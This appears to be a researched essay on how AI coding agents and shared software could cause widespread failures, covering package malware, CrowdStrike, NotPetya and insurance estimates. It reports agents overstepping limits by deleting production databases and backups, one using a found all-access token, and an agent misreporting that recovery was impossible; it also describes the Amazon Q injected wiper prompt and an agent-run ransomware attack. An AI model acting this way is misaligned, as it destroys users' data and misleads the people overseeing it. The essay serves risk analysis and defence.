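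If a scanner finds the fault after 100 minutes, whether or not anyone has installed the release, the same wait cuts installations from 1,000 to 100. Both kinds of discovery happen. Aikido's monitoring system flagged the malware in chalk and debug, whereas people found the LiteLLM malware because a bug in it crashed a machine. Paterson suggests that registries hold every release for a few days before distributing it, which would give scanners time to check it before anyone installs it.

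An agent's honest mistake will probably be like the example where people notice the problem only after installing the code. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* likewise warns that waiting to install new versions doesn't protect against unintentionally insecure code.

### After the bad releases were gone

Microsoft repaired the durabletask package quickly. The earlier good versions remain available, and the maintainers have released version 1.5.0, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-207* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities. But withdrawing a package doesn't invalidate the passwords its code has already stolen.

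The attacker returned 17 days later, apparently through the same contributor's account. Microsoft may not have replaced all the stolen passwords, in which case the quick withdrawal fixed the package but left the attacker's access intact. In another case, PyPI (2024) found that someone who had attacked the Ultralytics package published a second round of malicious releases with a token that nobody had revoked.

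Finding every infected file is also difficult. Paganini (2026) reports in *Miasma Worm Compromises 73 Microsoft GitHub Repositories* that Miasma encrypts its code differently for each infection. A search for exact copies of one known file would therefore miss the others.

GitHub's response also caused damage. One of the 73 repositories it disabled was Azure/functions-action, which contains the official tool for deploying code from GitHub to Azure Functions. Every automated workflow that used version 1 of the tool stopped working. Kurmi reports that more than 20 developers described broken deployments in a Microsoft support thread, and that Microsoft recommended other ways to deploy while it investigated.

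Kurmi advises developers to refer to an exact commit instead of the label "v1", which the tool's owner can move to different code. This would protect them if "v1" were moved to bad code, but not if the repository were disabled, because the commit is stored there too. To keep using the tool after a takedown, they would need their own copy.

Removing a shared component can therefore lead to a common-cause failure, just as a bad release can. Nobody has published evidence of malware in functions-action, so its users may have been unable to deploy because of a fault in a different repository. GitHub still had good reason to act before it knew which repositories were infected, since waiting would have given the attacker more time. A failed deployment also usually does less harm than stolen passwords, because the existing version of the service keeps running.

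### When agents delete live data

Version control doesn't normally cover a company's live data, such as orders and customer accounts, which sit in a database outside the repository. If an agent deletes the database, the company needs a backup.

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a project run by the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, and that the agent deleted it during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Lemkin later wrote that he had recovered the data by rolling the database back, although the agent had told him this was impossible.

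On April 24, 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and one command, which also deleted the backups. The agent had been trying to fix something unrelated, according to *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, the company that hosted the database. The agent found a token on the user's machine that gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, but the interface the agent used deleted data immediately.

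Railway first indicated that it couldn't recover the database or any backups, but later restored the data, apparently in full, as Tom's Hardware reports. Railway probably used its off-site disaster backups. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss", though Railway's account contradicts the data loss.

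Another Railway customer got a worse answer that month. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost*, the customer asked whether any copy remained of data deleted on April 13. An employee replied that deletion through the same interface was immediate and permanent. The customer doesn't appear to have blamed an agent, but the reply suggests that getting data back could depend on more than whether a backup existed. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to that interface, so such a deletion can now be reversed if somebody notices within two days.

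Backups don't always restore everything. According to *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one in July 2026 and destroyed it, and the backups restored only part of the data. A backup contains only what was in the database when the backup was made. If a company backs up at midnight and an agent deletes the database at 6 p.m., the company loses 18 hours of orders.

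Files on a developer's computer can be just as exposed. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* describes a claim that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the deletion to junctions, links that make one folder appear inside another. A program that doesn't check for these links before deleting a folder can also delete files elsewhere, much like the invented package with the missing safety check. Git could restore only the files somebody had committed.

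Toolmakers have started to block such commands. When Prisma, a popular database tool, detects an agent, it now refuses to run its most destructive commands until a person consents, according to the company's *Stop your AI agent dropping your database*. An agent that bypasses Prisma, as the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's website, would avoid this check.

These cases show that agents can delete data much faster than people can restore it, but each involved a single project or developer. Recovery would be harder if many companies needed it at once. If a hosting company's engineers could restore 100 databases a day and a faulty package deleted 5,000 in one morning, the last customer would wait 50 days, even if every backup had survived. Automatic restoration would shorten the wait, unless the fault had also damaged the restoration tools.

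### Flaws that build up slowly

A flaw that agents have copied for months is spread across many commits, so reverting one commit can't remove every copy. Suppose there is only one copy of the refund code without its certificate check in January, and the number of copies doubles every month. By July there are 64. Reverting the January commit would remove one of them. Restoring the project to its state before that commit would remove them all, along with six months of good work. To keep that work, the team would have to find and edit each copy.

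Agents could do much of that work, but someone would first have to know there was a flaw to look for. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, agents asked to check their own code found the copied flaw about 70% of the time. At that rate, one search would leave about 19 of the 64 copies. Three searches would leave about two if each missed copies at random. If every search missed the same copies, more searches would still leave 19.

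A fault can also go unnoticed for longer than the backups are kept. Suppose an agent's code calculates refunds slightly wrongly for 90 days before anyone notices, and the company keeps each backup for 30 days. Reverting the code corrects future refunds, but every remaining backup contains wrong balances. The company can recalculate them if it kept the original transactions. If the code also overwrote those, nobody may be able to work out what each customer is owed.

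A flaw that takes six months to spread gives reviewers and auditors six months to find it, and a missing certificate check does no harm until somebody exploits it. But if criminals discovered the flaw in July, the company would have to fix all 64 copies at once, and any copy it missed would still expose customers' payments.

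## From a widespread incident to a catastrophe

Agents have already deleted live databases, and attackers have put malicious code into hundreds of packages within four hours. People recovered from most of these incidents. For one like them to become a catastrophe, four more things would have to be true of it:

- The failure destroys data or stops systems from working, rather than only stealing passwords or leaving a flaw that nobody uses.
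- It reaches systems that people outside the software industry depend on, such as hospitals, payments and food deliveries.
- It starts in most places at nearly the same time, so the first victims can't warn the rest.
- Recovery fails, or takes longer than people can manage without the systems.

The incidents described so far each meet one or two of these conditions. The deletion at PocketOS was destructive but affected one small company. ChainDrop was fast but mainly stole passwords. Amazon's outage of March 5, 2026 stopped many shoppers from checking out, but only for six hours, and they could buy elsewhere.

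How long people can withstand a failure depends on what they have in reserve. Suppose a failure keeps a hospital from ordering medicine for ten days. Its patients may not notice if it has two weeks' supply, but if it has only four days' supply, they go without medicine for six days.

### An instruction to delete everything

The closest known case of a destructive instruction sent to many agents occurred in July 2025. An official release of the extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, in the code editor VS Code contained an attacker's instruction to wipe users' machines.

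The attacker got in through the project's automatic build service. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), anyone could propose a change containing code that read the build server's memory and extracted the repository's password-like token. The service ran such code before anyone had approved the change. The token had broader permissions than it should have, so the attacker could use it to commit malicious code directly (AWS, 2025).

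Zenity's *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* reconstructs the next steps from public logs. On July 13, the attacker added the instruction to a backup file that wasn't part of the extension. A second commit changed the packaging script to copy that file into the extension only when building a public release, so tests ran on a clean version. Amazon released the result, version 1.84.0, on Thursday, July 17, at 20:29 UTC. The replacement came out 31.5 hours later, early on Saturday, so the bad version was the newest one throughout Friday.

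The instruction was for the agent to "clean a system to a near-factory state" and delete the user's cloud resources. The planted code was meant to pass this instruction to Q's command-line program with all tools trusted and all questions turned off, so no approval prompt would have appeared. The model would have received the instruction as if the user had typed it.

Amazon says a syntax error stopped the attack and that it did not affect any customer's resources. The code did start on users' machines, according to Wiz's *CodeBreach*. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* adds that it ran when the extension launched but couldn't call the command-line program. The attacker claimed to have made the code defective on purpose, as a warning, and 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* judged the risk of wiping to be low. Some of the story is hard to check. Zenity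 found no trace of the June pull request the attacker described, and the technology news site The Stack reported that Amazon appeared to be deleting public evidence of the attacker's activity.

Nobody has published the number of people who received version 1.84.0. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports more than 964,000 installs since the extension's launch, but that total includes people who had since removed it or didn't open the editor that Friday. The attack also needed the separate command-line program, which many users may not have had. Suppose that 100,000 people opened the editor with the bad version, a fifth of them had the program, and the model followed the injected prompt half the time. Without the error, about 10,000 agents would have started deleting files.

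Whether that would have been a catastrophe depends mostly on what those 10,000 people could delete. A company can replace a developer's laptop, but it would be in much more trouble if the developer's cloud account could also delete the live database and its backups, as the token at PocketOS could.

The case is good evidence that a destructive instruction can get through a large company's release process. Neither tests nor reviewers stopped the instruction, and it failed because of a mistake or the attacker's restraint. The case is weaker evidence about how long a working attack would last. Amazon took about 27 hours to merge the correction, but users would have complained much sooner if their files had been disappearing.

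A similar weakness turned up within six months. AWS (2026) disclosed in January that badly written filters on four of its public repositories could have let an outsider gain administrative permissions. One of them holds the toolkit that JavaScript programs use to connect to Amazon's cloud. This time security researchers found the problem first.

### Seventy-eight minutes in July 2024

An honest mistake in ordinary software, with no coding agents involved, has already done far more damage than the Amazon Q attack. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to the program that watches its customers' computers for signs of attack, and the update crashed Windows machines around the world.

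CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor went out in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Updates to the list of suspicious behaviour that the sensor looks for, including the faulty update, went out quickly and without those stages. A bug in the program that checked the faulty update let it through, and CrowdStrike trusted the result partly because earlier updates of the same type had worked. When the sensor loaded the new file, it tried to read memory outside the permitted area, and Windows crashed.

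CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). This protected machines that hadn't yet received the update but didn't restart the ones that had crashed. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that the recommended repair was simple, but somebody had to carry it out on each computer unless the company could automate it. More than 97% of Windows sensors were running again by July 24, SC Media (2024) reports. On the evening of July 29 the figure was about 99%, which is within the normal weekly variation, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Full recovery therefore took up to 200 times as long as withdrawing the update.

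The 8.5 million machines were less than 1% of Windows computers, but they included many that run essential services. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimates that the outage affected a quarter of the 500 largest US companies, including all six airlines in that group and about three-quarters of the health and banking companies. It puts their direct losses at $5.4 billion, including $1.9 billion for healthcare companies and about $860 million for the airlines. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, published the estimate five days after the update. The estimate excludes Microsoft and every company outside the 500, so the worldwide loss was presumably higher.

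The CrowdStrike outage was a common-cause failure that clearly meets the conditions of reach and timing. But it stopped computers without deleting their data, and nearly all were working again within 11 days.

### What NotPetya destroyed

Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware on June 27, 2017 to damage organisations in Ukraine. Like the CrowdStrike outage, NotPetya involved no coding agents, but it was designed to be destructive. The White House called it "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history" (Fortune, 2018).

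*Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) traces how NotPetya spread and what it cost. The attackers first broke into M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used for tax reports. The malware reached international companies through their Ukrainian offices. It then moved between computers by exploiting a flaw in Windows and by collecting administrators' passwords from memory. Microsoft had already released a patch for the flaw, but the malware could use passwords from one unpatched computer to get into patched ones. NotPetya therefore combined a common cause with contagion. It encrypted the data on each machine and demanded a ransom, but its makers had no system for keeping track of the keys, so paying was useless.

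The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, which its chairman said would normally take at least six months, according to CIO Dive. Maersk had almost no working computer systems during those ten days, but its volume fell by only 20% because employees handled the rest by hand. Its chief executive told investors that no data was lost and ships ran normally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017). A European delivery business owned by FedEx took longer to recover. Six weeks after the attack, it was still using manual processes and its customers still faced delays.

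The eight listed companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied reported costs of about $1.8 billion. Their customers lost an estimated $7.3 billion, with the losses concentrated among those with few alternative suppliers. But the researchers found no significant effect on the customers' own customers. Affected companies used their savings and borrowed from banks, which let them maintain investment and employment. The total of about $9.1 billion leaves out companies in Ukraine and Russia, as well as hospitals and government agencies.

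M.E.Doc also shows that popularity is an imperfect guide to how much damage a bad update can do. A tax program for one country would rank low on any worldwide list of important software, but this one ran inside the networks of companies that moved freight and made vaccines.

NotPetya was destructive as well as fast and far-reaching, so it came closer to a catastrophe than the CrowdStrike outage did. People still recovered, because they had working machines to start from, suppliers to switch to, banks that would lend, and employees who knew how to do the work on paper.

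### Loss estimates and their assumptions

The best-known estimate of what an AI catastrophe might cost is much higher than the losses from either disaster. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), working with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, estimated direct damage at about $100 billion and wider economic damage in the trillions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). The direct damage would be about 11 times the estimated losses from NotPetya.

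The figure in the trillions depends on insurers withdrawing their cover, businesses becoming reluctant to use AI and investors moving their money elsewhere. Such a downturn could do a lot of harm, but it could happen even if the damaged systems were restored. PYMNTS gives no probability or scenario for the $100 billion figure, so that figure doesn't show how likely shared code is to cause such losses. Some people in the insurance industry call the warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies.

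Losses from AI agents may be harder to estimate than losses from hurricanes because insurers have few past claims to learn from, as Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* notes. Estimates for the CrowdStrike outage varied widely even though everyone knew what had happened. Fortune (2024) reports that the broker Guy Carpenter expected insured losses of $300 million to $1 billion, while the risk analysts at CyberCube expected $400 million to $1.5 billion.

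Insurers' main concern is that many customers will claim at once. Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* explains that insurance works because most customers' premiums cover the losses of a few, which is only possible if the losses are largely independent. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI's Hidden Ceiling?* warns that a failure in a shared model or agent program could instead produce thousands of claims from otherwise unrelated companies. Cueto's *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (2026) reports that the insurer Zurich similarly warned in November 2026 that seemingly independent AI systems may share hidden weaknesses.

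Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the CrowdStrike losses it counted. If the same share applied to a $100 billion loss, insurers would owe $10 billion to $20 billion. Reuters reports that the cyber insurance market was worth nearly $15 billion last year. Some claims would fall under other kinds of policy. Companies would have to cover at least $80 billion themselves, and they might all ask the same banks for loans at the same time.

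### Whether people could still make the repairs

People who expect worse disasters argue that past recoveries depended on spare human capacity that companies are now removing. Maersk had employees who could run a shipping business without computers, and CrowdStrike's customers had staff who could repair machines by hand. A company that gives most of this work to agents may not keep enough people who know how to do it.

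When machines have to be repaired one at a time, recovery time depends heavily on how many people are available to do the work. If each of the 8.5 million crashed machines had taken 15 minutes to repair, the work would have taken about 2.1 million hours. Some 27,000 people working eight hours a day could have finished it in ten days. A third as many would have needed a month, which is longer than many businesses and hospitals could manage with improvised systems.

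Agents might be unavailable for repairs because the failure has stopped them too, for instance if it affects the company that runs their model. They might also be running but unreliable. An agent that left out a safety check because neighbouring code lacked it could leave it out again while rebuilding the service. Engineers would then have to repair agent-written code that few people had read, and some companies are already doing less code review.

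Greater autonomy also makes the first condition easier to meet, because more agents have enough access to destroy something. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it believes was the first ransomware attack that an AI agent carried out from start to finish. Artzt and deVadoss write that the agent took more than 600 actions, encrypted a company's live database and then destroyed it. The agent displayed the encryption key once and didn't save it, so paying the ransom could not have brought the data back. It got in through passwords that nobody had changed and a flaw that already had a fix. Many other companies have the same weaknesses.

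That was an attack on one company. Neither NotPetya nor the CrowdStrike outage shows whether recovery would fail without agents, because people led the repairs in both. Agents could also make recovery faster. CrowdStrike's chief executive credited automated techniques with speeding up the repairs in 2024, and a working agent could search thousands of projects for a known flaw much faster than a person. A company whose usual agents had failed might switch to another provider's if it had arranged access beforehand.

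The danger is therefore greatest for companies that need a particular agent to restore the service that agent depends on. A company could test whether it has this problem by rehearsing a recovery with its agents switched off.

### Why destructive mistakes seldom travel far

Skeptics have good reasons to think that an agent's mistake would rarely meet all four conditions. People notice a destructive mistake and stop copying it. Suppose other projects copy a piece of code once every ten days on average. If the code wrecks its own project after one day, it will have been copied an average of 0.1 times, compared with six times if it does no harm for 60 days. And when a reckless agent deletes a database, it leaves no code behind for others to copy.

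NotPetya avoided this trade-off because its makers designed it to spread through a network before victims could react. An honest mistake could avoid it only if the damage were delayed, as with a fault that appears on a certain date. Such faults happen, but they are a small share of all mistakes.

This is a strong argument against contagion but not against a common cause. CrowdStrike's faulty update, for example, reached 8.5 million machines even though the problem was obvious within minutes.

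The number of changes that agents make also matters. Suppose agents' mistakes get into 10,000 releases a year, that one mistake in 1,000 destroys data, and that one in 1,000 is in software that essential services share. If the two are unrelated, a mistake that destroys data in shared software will occur about once a century. If agents make 100 times as many mistakes, it will occur about once a year. Companies usually check their most important software more carefully, which would make such mistakes rarer, but CrowdStrike's software was important and its check failed.

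Varied software and partly separate systems also give some protection. The CrowdStrike update didn't affect Mac or Linux computers, and NotPetya cost the advertising company WPP only about $15 million, partly because its systems weren't fully connected. But worldwide variety doesn't help an industry much if its companies all use the same software. More than 99% of Windows machines were unaffected by the CrowdStrike update, yet every airline in Parametrix's sample suffered losses.

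Backups make permanent data loss unlikely as long as the agent can't delete them. An agent with a developer's ordinary permissions shouldn't be able to reach a copy kept offline or under a separate account. If a failure deleted data at thousands of companies, those with such copies would face a long outage rather than permanent loss. The others would have to rely on their hosting provider's backups.

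Staged releases address the timing condition. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to send its quick updates to a small group of machines first. If it had sent the faulty update to only 1% of the machines that crashed, the fault would have affected 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. A fault triggered only on a later date would still get through every stage.
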